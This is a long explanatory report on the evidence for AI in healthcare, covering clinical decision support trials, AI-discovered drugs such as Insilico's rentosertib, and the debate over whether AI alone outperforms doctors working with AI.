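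A benefit that small could still be worth paying for. If the AI cut failures from 2.0% to 1.8%, it would prevent one failure for every 500 patients. At four cents a patient, the model would cost $20 per failure prevented, not counting training, maintenance and officers' time. Health systems will therefore have to decide whether to use some cheap tools without a conclusive trial. They could get better evidence by first testing the tools on higher-risk patients, such as newborns with fever, because the same relative benefit would prevent more failures and a smaller trial could detect it.

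### What reviews of the trials conclude

Intensive care can test whether low risk explains weak results, because many of its patients die. In *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) found ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients in total. Eight trials improved at least one process measure, such as how early staff noticed a patient getting worse or how closely they followed protocols. Only two reported fewer deaths, one using a sepsis prediction model and the other an early-warning system.

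An alert does not necessarily save lives just because patients are at high risk. Intensive care staff already watch their patients closely, and an earlier warning saves a life only if it prompts an effective treatment that they would otherwise have started too late. Two of the ten trials found fewer deaths, which shows that this can happen but is no reason to expect it from the next product.

*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes a further counterexample, an American study of 6,848 patients with pneumonia in which decision support was associated with 38% lower odds of death within 30 days. More patients also went straight home instead of being admitted to hospital. The review attributes these results to clinicians using the advice as part of their normal work, whereas tools that only displayed alerts did less well. This fits Penda's experience, but hospitals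 in the pneumonia study switched to the software in stages, so a milder winter or other improvements in care could account for some of the fall in deaths.

In a more favourable review of cardiology trials, AI improved both clinical workflow and patients' outcomes (EMJ's *AI Boosts Cardiovascular Care Outcomes*). The review covers diagnostic imaging as well as advice, so it is weaker evidence about decision support than the trials of single tools.

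None of this work suggests that AI advice saves clinicians much time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, combined three studies that timed clinicians with and without a language model. Clinicians using the model took 0.4 minutes longer on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Kenyan consultations did not get shorter either. Health systems should therefore buy decision support to improve care rather than to shorten queues.

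In primary care, Naye and colleagues found only 11 studies up to June 2025 that compared AI decision support with usual care or older software. All came from rich countries. The four experiments had a high risk of bias, and the other seven studies had a serious or critical risk. Benefits were most consistent for well-defined tasks such as screening and referral. Only two studies planned in advance how to measure harm. None reported how often clinicians followed or overrode the advice, so when a tool made no difference, it is unclear whether its advice was poor or clinicians ignored it.

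## AI in drug discovery

In drug discovery, AI supports chemists and biologists rather than clinicians. It may help them find new treatments, whereas better medical advice can only steer patients towards existing ones. Patients have more protection from an unproven drug than from most unproven clinical software, because a company normally has to show in trials that a drug works before selling it.

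### From a target to an approved drug

Drug discovery usually starts with a target, often a protein that seems to help cause the disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then alter it until the body absorbs it well and does not clear it too fast. They test the best versions in cells and animals and choose one, the preclinical candidate, for human trials. Phase 1 trials check the drug's safety in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials are the first real test of whether it helps patients. Phase 3 trials repeat that test in more people, and then a regulator reviews the results.

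AI can rank possible drug targets by combining gene activity data with published research, propose molecules that fit a target, and predict which ones will be toxic. It can also suggest which disease to test a drug in, or which patients are most likely to respond. So far companies mostly use AI to design molecules, typically against targets that biologists already know, according to Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. Fewer use it to find the target or choose the disease or patients.

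AI saves time mainly before clinical trials begin. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites figures from the investment data firm PitchBook showing that companies built around AI take 12 to 18 months to reach a drug candidate, compared with two and a half to four years elsewhere. Trials and review take much longer, averaging 10.5 years from the start of phase 1 to approval, according to a figure cited in *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024), by the Washington think tank ITIF.

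Most of the cost of developing a drug comes from clinical trials. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the cost of the three phases at $670.8 million for a cancer drug, including failures and the cost of capital, and the drug's chance of passing all three at less than 5%. According to ProMarket, most of the often-quoted $2.6 billion cost of a new drug pays for trials and failed candidates.

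Trials are also taking longer, and the gaps between them have grown by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's 2026 review. The institute is the research arm of a company that sells health data and runs trials. Roland, who works at IQVIA, cites slow patient enrolment as a critical reason.

### How Insilico found rentosertib

The best-documented AI drug is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). IPF scars the lungs, making it increasingly hard to breathe, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Much of the public information about the drug comes from its developer, Insilico Medicine, which has a large stake in its success.

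*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper et al., 2024) describes how researchers used Insilico's target-finding software, PandaOmics, to identify TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). The software analysed molecular data from the tissue of IPF patients, along with scientific papers, grant applications and trial records. It scored genes in several ways, for example by how closely they connect to genes already tied to the disease. The researchers restricted the search to kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and filtered for novelty and for targets that a small molecule could block. TNIK ranked first. Earlier studies had linked it to several processes that drive scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for IPF.

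People made some of the important choices, including the type of protein to target. To validate the software, Insilico trained it on data from before a certain date and checked whether it picked out targets that drug companies turned to later. This tests whether the software can anticipate the industry's interests, but it is weaker evidence that the software can find targets that work, because many of the industry's targets fail.

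A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit the pocket where TNIK binds ATP, the molecule that fuels it. Other kinases have similar pockets, so the researchers favoured molecules that also reached into a neighbouring cavity, which varies more between kinases. Chemists made and tested the most promising molecules. The first bound TNIK tightly but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. Further rounds of changes produced rentosertib. In mice with scarred lungs, the lowest dose reduced the scarred area by more than half.

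Ren and colleagues put the time from target to candidate at about 18 months, which would be one to two and a half years shorter than PitchBook's figure for other companies. They then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters, "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

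### What the trial in 71 patients found

Insilico's phase 2a trial, a small early form of phase 2, enrolled 71 patients in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the design, in which patients took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo for 12 weeks and could stay on their usual drugs. The researchers mainly assessed safety, but also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

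Forced vital capacity changed by an average of +98.4 ml in the 60 mg group (95% CI 10.9 to 185.9) and −20.3 ml in the placebo group (95% CI −116.1 to 75.6), according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

The two groups differ by about 119 ml, but each had only about 18 patients. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the difference between about 10 ml in favour of the placebo and nearly 250 ml in favour of the drug, a range that just includes no effect. Insilico also highlights the 60 mg group out of three doses, and the best of several results tends to overstate the true effect. Results for quality of life were largely inconclusive, though patients on 60 mg reported less trouble with coughing.

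In Saintsing's *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*, Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist not involved in the trial, pointed out that rentosertib brought no extra benefit to patients already taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, the two drugs available at the time. He wanted Insilico to explain this before running a larger trial, since the older drugs will soon lose their patents and become cheaper. The trial was too small to settle whether rentosertib helps these patients, because splitting 18 patients by their other drugs leaves about half a dozen in each subgroup. Cruwys also noted that Insilico had used the industry's standard data and animal tests for IPF, which have mostly led to drugs that failed in later trials.

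Insilico skipped phase 2b, the larger trial that usually precedes phase 3, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The company was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong at the time. Skipping the trial saves time, but that saving doesn't come from AI, and it leaves phase 3 as the first large test of whether the drug works.

In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in a phase 3 trial, which will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. If the two groups are the same size and results vary as much as in phase 2a, the margin of error on the difference between them would shrink from about ±125 ml to about ±40 ml. Results will probably vary more over a year, but an effect of 119 ml should still be easy to detect if it is real.

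Insilico calls this the first phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Whether that is true depends on what counts as such a drug, because Generate:Biomedicines, another AI-based company, took its lead drug into phase 3 earlier, according to a news report carried by Patsnap.

Proffitt reports that Insilico hopes to enrol the last patient by November 2028, have results by December 2029 and win approval by September 2030. Zhavoronkov dates the discovery of the target to the end of 2019, so the whole route would take nearly 11 years. The stage that AI shortened took a year and a half of that. Enrolment would take 26 months. Insilico expects to need about 50 sites, so each would recruit one patient every four months. Better chemistry will not speed up enrolment, but software that searches hospital records for eligible patients might.

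### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

In the standard source on success rates, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) looked at more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports. Only ten had completed phase 2, and four of those succeeded.

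The phase 1 result, 21 successes in 24, is probably not luck. Historically, 40% to 65% of drugs have passed phase 1, and even at 65% the chance of 21 or more successes would be only about 1%. The phase 2 result, four successes in ten, is too small a sample to show whether AI helped. Jayatunga and colleagues compare it with a historical average of about 40% and see no gain, while PitchBook compares it with a current industry average of 29% and sees one. If AI made no difference and the true rate were 29%, ten drugs would still produce four or more successes about a third of the time.

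*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a sensible explanation for the difference between the phases. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase 2 tests the biological hypothesis that acting on the target will help the patient.

Another, less flattering explanation for the phase 1 result is that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Andreas Bender and colleagues make this point in work cited by *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. The label "AI-discovered" is also loose. Jayatunga and colleagues counted molecules that AI designed, older drugs that it matched to a new disease, vaccines, and drugs aimed at targets it had found. An older drug that people have already taken safely should pass phase 1 easily, whether or not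 software suggested the new use.

Roland's 2026 figures partly address this problem by including only programmes with verified use of AI and comparing them with other programmes at small companies. In the most recent three years, 75% of the AI programmes passed phase 1, well above the rate for the others. Phase 2 success rates were similar in the two groups, and too few drugs had finished phase 3 to compare. The number of AI programmes was small, and success rates across the industry had not changed since the year before.

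The latest count of AI-enabled drugs in trials, from Haque and Sai-Palm's 2026 cancer conference abstract *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, is 117 drugs from 63 companies. Of these, 60 had got through phase 1 and eight through phase 2. The figures are as reported in IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). IntuitionLabs sells AI services, but its account of the field is not especially flattering.

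### Failures, and no approval yet

Several of the best-known AI drugs have failed or stalled. In September 2024 Recursion reported that its drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels was safe but showed little evidence of working, and its shares fell sharply, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). The review *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug did not work. Exscientia stopped developing a drug after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of its type did little. All three drugs failed, or were expected to fail, on efficacy, which fits the phase 2 figures.

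Other AI-discovered drugs were dropped earlier in development. The developers of DSP-1181, one of the first AI-designed molecules tested in people, dropped it despite a good safety record in phase 1. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* uses it to show that fast discovery does not guarantee progress. IntuitionLabs also lists SGR-2921, whose trial ended after two deaths. AI-discovered drugs can still prove unsafe, even if they pass phase 1 more often than other drugs.

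No AI-discovered drug had won full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration by mid-October 2026, according to an update by IntuitionLabs. The agency does not record whether a company used AI, so trackers may disagree about which drug is first. Takeda's zasocitinib, for instance, could reach the market before rentosertib, but some trackers may not count it as AI-discovered. Buyers seem to treat the field as promising but unproven. In March 2026, for example, Eli Lilly agreed to pay Insilico up to $2.75 billion, but only $115 million of it upfront.

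### Two years sooner, or more drugs that work

Suppose a drug takes four years to go from target to first human trial, then eight years to get through trials and review. If AI halves the first stage, the drug arrives after 10 years instead of 12. Even eliminating that stage would save only four years. Because the stages run one after another, each year saved in the first brings the drug to market a year sooner, as long as the drug does not then wait longer for its next trial. A hospital, by contrast, can lose the time it saves on a step that is not its bottleneck. If trials and review take 10.5 years, as ITIF estimates, halving the first stage still saves two years, but out of 14.5.

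Two years matter a great deal to someone with IPF, but speed does not change how many drugs work. Suppose 100 candidates enter phase 1, half pass, 30% of those pass phase 2, and 55% of those remaining pass phase 3 and win approval. These round numbers are meant to be roughly realistic.

| Scenario | Pass phase 1 | Pass phase 2 | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 50 | 15 | 8.3 |
| Phase 1 success rises to 80% | 80 | 24 | 13.2 |
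| Phase 2 success rises to 40% | 50 | 20 | 11.0 |
| Both | 80 | 32 | 17.6 |

The phase 1 improvement, which is the one supported by evidence, lowers the cost per approved drug only a little, even though it seems to help more than the phase 2 improvement. The company runs 80 phase 2 trials instead of 50, and 56 fail instead of 35, so each approved drug still takes about six phase 2 trials. Raising phase 2 success to 40% cuts that number to about four and a half.

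A higher phase 2 success rate would also benefit patients more than faster development. At the starting rates, 8.3 drugs arrive in year 12 and give patients a combined 165 years of use by year 32. If all of them arrived two years sooner, that total would rise by 10%. If phase 2 success rose to 40% and the drugs arrived on the old schedule, it would rise by 33%.

It will take a long time to find out whether AI can raise the phase 2 success rate. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 40% success rate from an industry average of 30%, researchers would need about 170 AI-discovered drugs to complete phase 2. Jayatunga and colleagues had data on ten, and Haque and Sai-Palm found only 117 in trials of any kind.

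## Does a doctor with AI do better than AI alone?

Most of the tools described so far leave a clinician in charge of each case, on the assumption that a doctor who checks the AI will do better than the AI alone. Four writers challenged that assumption in the August 2026 *JAMA* article *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist who has advised the White House on health policy; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, where Emanuel teaches; Neal Khosla, who runs the virtual primary care company Curai Health; and his father Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist.

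The question soon became political. In late September the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", and physicians objected (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*).

### The argument in *JAMA*

Emanuel and his co-authors argue that language models already rival or outperform physicians at five mental tasks: getting the relevant facts from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing what guidelines recommend, and managing chronic disease. Their claim excludes physical work, such as surgery and childbirth, and radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

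They then argue, more contentiously, that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who supervises it will make care worse. They expect AI alone to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis and a 2025 review. The meta-analysis combined 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, and found that pairing humans with AI improved results when the humans were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. The review covered 52 clinical studies and found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. The article's four writers blame algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, which is strongest among experts. The writers also expect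 doctors who rely on AI to lose some of the skill they need to catch its mistakes.

They compare medicine with chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and for some years teams of humans and computers beat computers alone, but by 2017 computers alone had overtaken the best teams. The comparison only partly fits, because a chess program has complete information about the board, while a medical program has only the information that someone has entered or recorded.

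Two of the four writers stand to gain if readers believe them. Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI, whose models supply much of the evidence. His son has written that Curai set out to prove that AI could outperform humans at medicine's mental work (Southwick 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). In The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, the publishing commentator Kent Anderson calls the article "basically an ad in editorial clothing". The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. These interests are a good reason to read the cited studies closely, but they don't show that the studies are wrong.

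### Errors fixed and answers spoiled

A doctor who reviews an AI's answers can change the number of right ones in only two ways, so

hybrid accuracy = AI accuracy + errors the doctor corrects − right answers the doctor spoils

Suppose the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A doctor reviews them all, corrects 30 of the 100 errors and overrules 45 of the 900 right answers. Together they get 900 + 30 − 45 = 885 right, 15 fewer than the AI alone. The doctor overrules only 5% of the right answers, but there are nine times as many right answers as errors, so she loses more cases this way than she gains by correcting 30% of the errors.

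Let *c* be the share of the AI's errors that she corrects and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils. Her review helps only if the AI's accuracy is below

*c*/(*c* + *s*)

which here is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. With an AI that is right in 800 cases, she would raise the total to 820. With one that is right in 990, she would lower it to about 944. Emanuel made this point to Southwick: the better the AI, the likelier it is that a doctor's change is a mistake.

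Now suppose the software flags the cases where its confidence is low, and the doctor reviews only those. It flags 200 cases, which contain 80 of its 100 errors. At the same rates as before, she corrects 24 of the 80 errors and wrongly changes 6 of the 120 right answers. The result is 918 correct answers, compared with 900 for the AI alone, and she reads 200 cases instead of 1,000.

This works only if the software's warnings pick out cases it is more likely to get wrong. If it flagged 200 cases at random, they would contain about 20 errors. She would fix 6 of them but change 9 correct answers to wrong ones, leaving 897 correct. The software must be wrong on more than one in seven flagged cases for her review to raise the total. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, write that language models cannot reliably signal uncertainty, so a health system would have to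 test the warnings before relying on them.

The formula also counts every error equally. If the 30 errors the doctor fixed were missed heart attacks, and the 45 correct answers she changed were antibiotic choices only slightly better than hers, patients would be better off with her changes, even though they reduced the number of correct answers to 885.

Few studies have measured *c* and *s* directly, but *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* comes close. Clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from ear images, then saw the AI's diagnoses and could change their answers. They corrected 384 of their own errors and abandoned 46 right answers, a net gain of 338 correct diagnoses.

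The clinicians did little to improve on the AI's diagnoses. They rejected its diagnosis 104 times and were right in only 33 of those cases. In another 33 cases, they first agreed with a correct AI diagnosis and then switched to a wrong one. The AI may also have been wrong in some of the 71 cases where they rejected its diagnosis and erred. Overall, the clinicians' changes added at most five right answers to what the AI would have scored alone, and may have lost about 70.

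### Doctors, doctors with AI, and AI alone

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists three randomised studies that scored doctors with a language model, doctors without one, and the model alone on written cases. Goh and colleagues ran two with OpenAI's GPT-4, and McDuff and colleagues ran the third with a Google model. The last row of the table comes from *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, a randomised trial of reports on electrical tests of nerves and muscles.

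| Study | Task | Doctors | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning; 6 cases, 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, 2025 | Choosing tests and treatment; 5 cases, 92 doctors | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff, 2025 | Right diagnosis among ten suggestions; 302 cases, 20 doctors | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| *AI-Based EMG Reporting* | Reports on nerve and muscle tests | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

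In the three language-model studies, doctors with AI scored somewhat higher than doctors without it, but no higher than the AI alone. In the 2024 trial, their two-point gain could easily be due to chance, and GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. In the 2025 trial, doctors with AI roughly matched GPT-4 alone but took longer than doctors without it, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). In the nerve tests, by contrast, the AI was much worse than the doctors, who were evidently able to disregard its mistakes.

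More recent work mostly follows the same pattern. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped doctors whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs, but they again did not clearly beat the AI alone (*AI Consilium*). In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that AI helped junior specialists most with rare diseases, where they were weakest alone, though they sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

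The trial by Wu and colleagues is the most informative of these because its cases were real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, with the gaps and distracting details left in. Each of 101 American generalists wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the plans using specialists' ratings of the benefit and harm of thousands of possible actions.

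Doctors with AI wrote better plans than doctors without it, but still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. They exchanged only 1.8 messages with the AI on average, and they fell short mainly by leaving out useful steps it had suggested, rather than by overruling it. If they had included those steps, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors and the AI.

Hospitals could respond to that finding by changing the software so that each suggested step stays in the plan unless the doctor removes it, which is easier than overcoming doctors' distrust. Doctors can also help by adding steps the AI omitted, since omissions made up more than 80% of the AI systems' own severe errors. The risk is that plans fill up with unnecessary tests.

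Many of these studies tested models that are now out of date, but the *JAMA* article applies this objection selectively. It dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT, yet the GPT-4 trial is among its best evidence (epocrates). This is partly justified, because a newer model would probably also beat doctors if an older one did, while an older model's failure is weak evidence about newer ones. But that reasoning applies only to how AI performs alone. How well doctors work with AI may also change as they get used to it, and a 2024 trial can't show that.

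A hospital could also have the doctor and the AI judge each case separately and use a rule to combine their answers, instead of giving the doctor the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports better accuracy with this approach in a reanalysis of earlier experiments, including one in which 21 endoscopists judged growths in 504 colonoscopy videos.

Having a second doctor settle disagreements between the first doctor and the AI could be more accurate than using the AI alone. Suppose the AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, each doctor does so 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The first doctor and the AI would agree in 74% of cases, and they would be right in 97% of those. If the second doctor decided the other 26%, overall accuracy would be 92.8%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because doctors and the AI tend to get the same difficult cases wrong.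 The method also needs one doctor for every case and another for about a quarter of them, so it would not help a clinic that is short of doctors.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the opposite failure to algorithm aversion. In the formula, it lowers *c*, the share of the AI's errors that a doctor corrects, and it can make doctors score lower than they would have without help.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how flawed AI advice affects physicians' diagnoses. Their study in Pakistan included 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to judge its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult the AI. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. In one case, the patient's symptoms and blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disease, but the flawed suggestion was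 ALS, which is fatal, and it cited a test result that the physicians had never seen. Bihorac (2026) reports in *When you work with intelligent machines* that physicians who received the flawed advice averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

In a larger American experiment published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the same 457 clinicians with and without AI. When the clinicians saw systematically biased predictions about patients with acute respiratory failure, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on did little to help.

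These experiments show that doctors do not reliably catch AI errors, even after training, but they do not show that AI alone would have done better. An AI that is wrong in half of the cases would probably have scored below the physicians in Pakistan, who must have rejected some of its errors. The results apply to badly performing systems, whereas the *JAMA* argument is about very good ones.

Outside experiments, it is hard to tell whether a doctor who follows the AI is learning from it or deferring to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. Patient mortality did not change, although the hospitals were doing more scans.

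The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started looking less carefully. One result supports the first explanation. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the AI. But treatment can dissolve a clot within a month, and doctors do not rescan everyone, so these clear scans do not prove that the first diagnoses were wrong.

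Agreement rates have the same problem. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. The clinicians could see the list, so the figure may reflect the AI's accuracy or its influence on them.

### From written cases to real patients

A reader commenting on Prasad's essay raises an old objection to these studies, arguing that whenever a model beats doctors, a human expert has first assembled and checked the case. The reader says this leaves the doctor with nothing to add, because doctors usually contribute by finding out what is true. The reader cites a study of 2,400 real patients in which models did much worse when they had to gather the information themselves.

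Some of the evidence in the *JAMA* article is open to this objection. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists on 302 of them. A Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, with lower testing costs. But the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as they normally would for a difficult case.

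A Harvard-led study of OpenAI's o1 model, published in *Science* in 2026, came closer to practice. Five of its six experiments used reasoning exercises, on which the model far outscored doctors (89% to 34% on management, for example). The sixth used 76 real emergency department patients. Working only from the text available at triage, when staff first assess a patient, the model gave the exact diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases and the physicians in 55.3%, a difference of nine patients. However, hospital staff had already questioned the patients and written the notes.

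Newer systems can also gather some of the clinical information themselves. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes a simulated emergency department that Ferber and colleagues built from 574 hospital records, where the AI had to request examinations and tests itself. It diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly, while doctors, who were tested on 311 of the cases, diagnosed 78.1% correctly. However, the researchers generated the patients' side of the conversation from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they have made a diagnosis.

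Patients' own accounts are less orderly than discharge summaries. Bean and colleagues, at Oxford, asked members of the public to use a chatbot to identify the medical problem in a written scenario. They did far worse than the same kind of chatbot when the researchers gave it the written case directly. The physician Robert Wachter, whose book *A Giant Leap* argues that AI-aided physicians will provide the best care, cited the study to dispute the *JAMA* article, arguing that patients often do not know which of their symptoms matter.

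Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered him in a reply that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They call the Oxford experiment "just a bad study" because its participants described someone else's illness. A participant might read that the patient has the worst headache of her life and tell the chatbot about a bad headache, but a woman in that much pain would not understate it.

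The criticism is fair about the headache, since a patient knows how much her head hurts. It is weaker about other details, because she may not think to mention that her neck is stiff or that she has started a new medicine. A good chatbot would ask about these, so the Oxford result applies more to chatbots that wait for information than to systems that interview the patient.

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a system of the second kind. In its developers' test, trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors by text, without knowing which. AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 78% of cases and the doctors' in 66%. Specialists judged that AMIE drew out the patient's complaint well in 97% of consultations, compared with 50% for the doctors. The doctors were not used to working by text, which probably lowered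 their scores. Actors with scripts also give clearer answers than frightened or forgetful patients.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, then tried AMIE on 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and their clinician received the transcript and a summary. Eight weeks later, the researchers took each final diagnosis from the patient's chart. AMIE had listed it in 90% of cases and ranked it in its top three in 75%.

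Evaluators who did not know which was which then compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians'. They rated the diagnoses about equally good and the plans about equally safe and appropriate, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. This is close to a comparison of doctors using AI with AI alone, since the clinicians had seen AMIE's work. The clinicians did no worse than AMIE after seeing it, but they could also examine the patient and read the chart, which AMIE could not.

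The study had no control group, and it excluded emergencies, mental health problems and patients with more than one main complaint. A physician watched every conversation and corrected AMIE's mistakes with the patient afterwards. The physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%, which would be far too high for a service used by millions.

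The strongest evidence for the *JAMA* position comes from a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real virtual visits. An AI questioned each patient through a structured chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to that recommendation then saw the patient. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations better than the physicians' final decisions. Emanuel and Baker-Butler regard this as proof that AI alone can outperform a physician using AI, even when no one has organized the facts of the case for it first.

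The evidence is weaker than that. The physicians had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have read them, and a doctor who never read them was not working with the AI. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the visits were mostly for simple respiratory and urinary complaints, as Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out. The researchers also left out of the comparison the 21% of cases in which the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation.

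The 21% supports a different arrangement from the one the *JAMA* writers had in mind. An AI that declines a fifth of simple cases does what the flagging software did in the example of 918 right answers. If it mostly declines cases it would have got wrong, a clinic could let it handle the other four-fifths alone and give the rest to the doctor. The clinic would first need to know how often the AI was confident and wrong.

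Better recommendations, even in a fair comparison, would not show that patients benefit. Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco and one of Wu's co-authors, raises this objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He cites the Kenyan trial, where better notes did not clearly lead to better health. That trial tested advice to clinicians, so it doesn't show how AI alone would do, but it is a good reason to measure patients' health as well as the accuracy of recommendations.

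The *JAMA* article includes one example closer to a health outcome. In a small 2023 trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Adjusting insulin suits AI because a blood sugar reading soon shows whether the last dose was right, while a diagnosis made in one visit can rarely be checked so quickly.

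Emanuel accepts that few of the studies took place in real clinics, which he attributes to rules on liability, licensing and payment that were written for human doctors. A trial would settle much of the factual dispute if it randomly assigned patients to a doctor, a doctor with AI, or AI with a doctor on call for flagged cases, and if it was large enough to measure differences in treatment failures and hospital admissions.

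### What doctors are for

Wachter agrees that AI often beats doctors when it has a well-prepared set of facts, and he expects it to learn to extract the facts from messy cases too. But he disagrees about what should follow. He compares doctors to a hotel doorman. A manager who thinks a doorman's job is to open the door will replace him with an automatic door, and only then discover that he also greeted guests, called taxis and kept an eye on the street.

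Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that, unlike doormen, doctors can kill people by mistake. They cite an estimate of 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and compare AI supervised by a doctor to a human driver with automatic safety features, who still causes more deaths than a self-driving car. The estimate shows that doctors alone are a poor standard, which few people in this debate deny. The comparison with cars depends on a long record of the machine working by itself among real people, which medicine lacks.

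Prasad makes a different objection to the doorman argument. He accepts that patients need comfort, but suggests that the person who provides it need not be a doctor. He guesses that an oncologist spends about 5% of the week on conversations about the end of life, and asks why a nurse with a better bedside manner could not have them.

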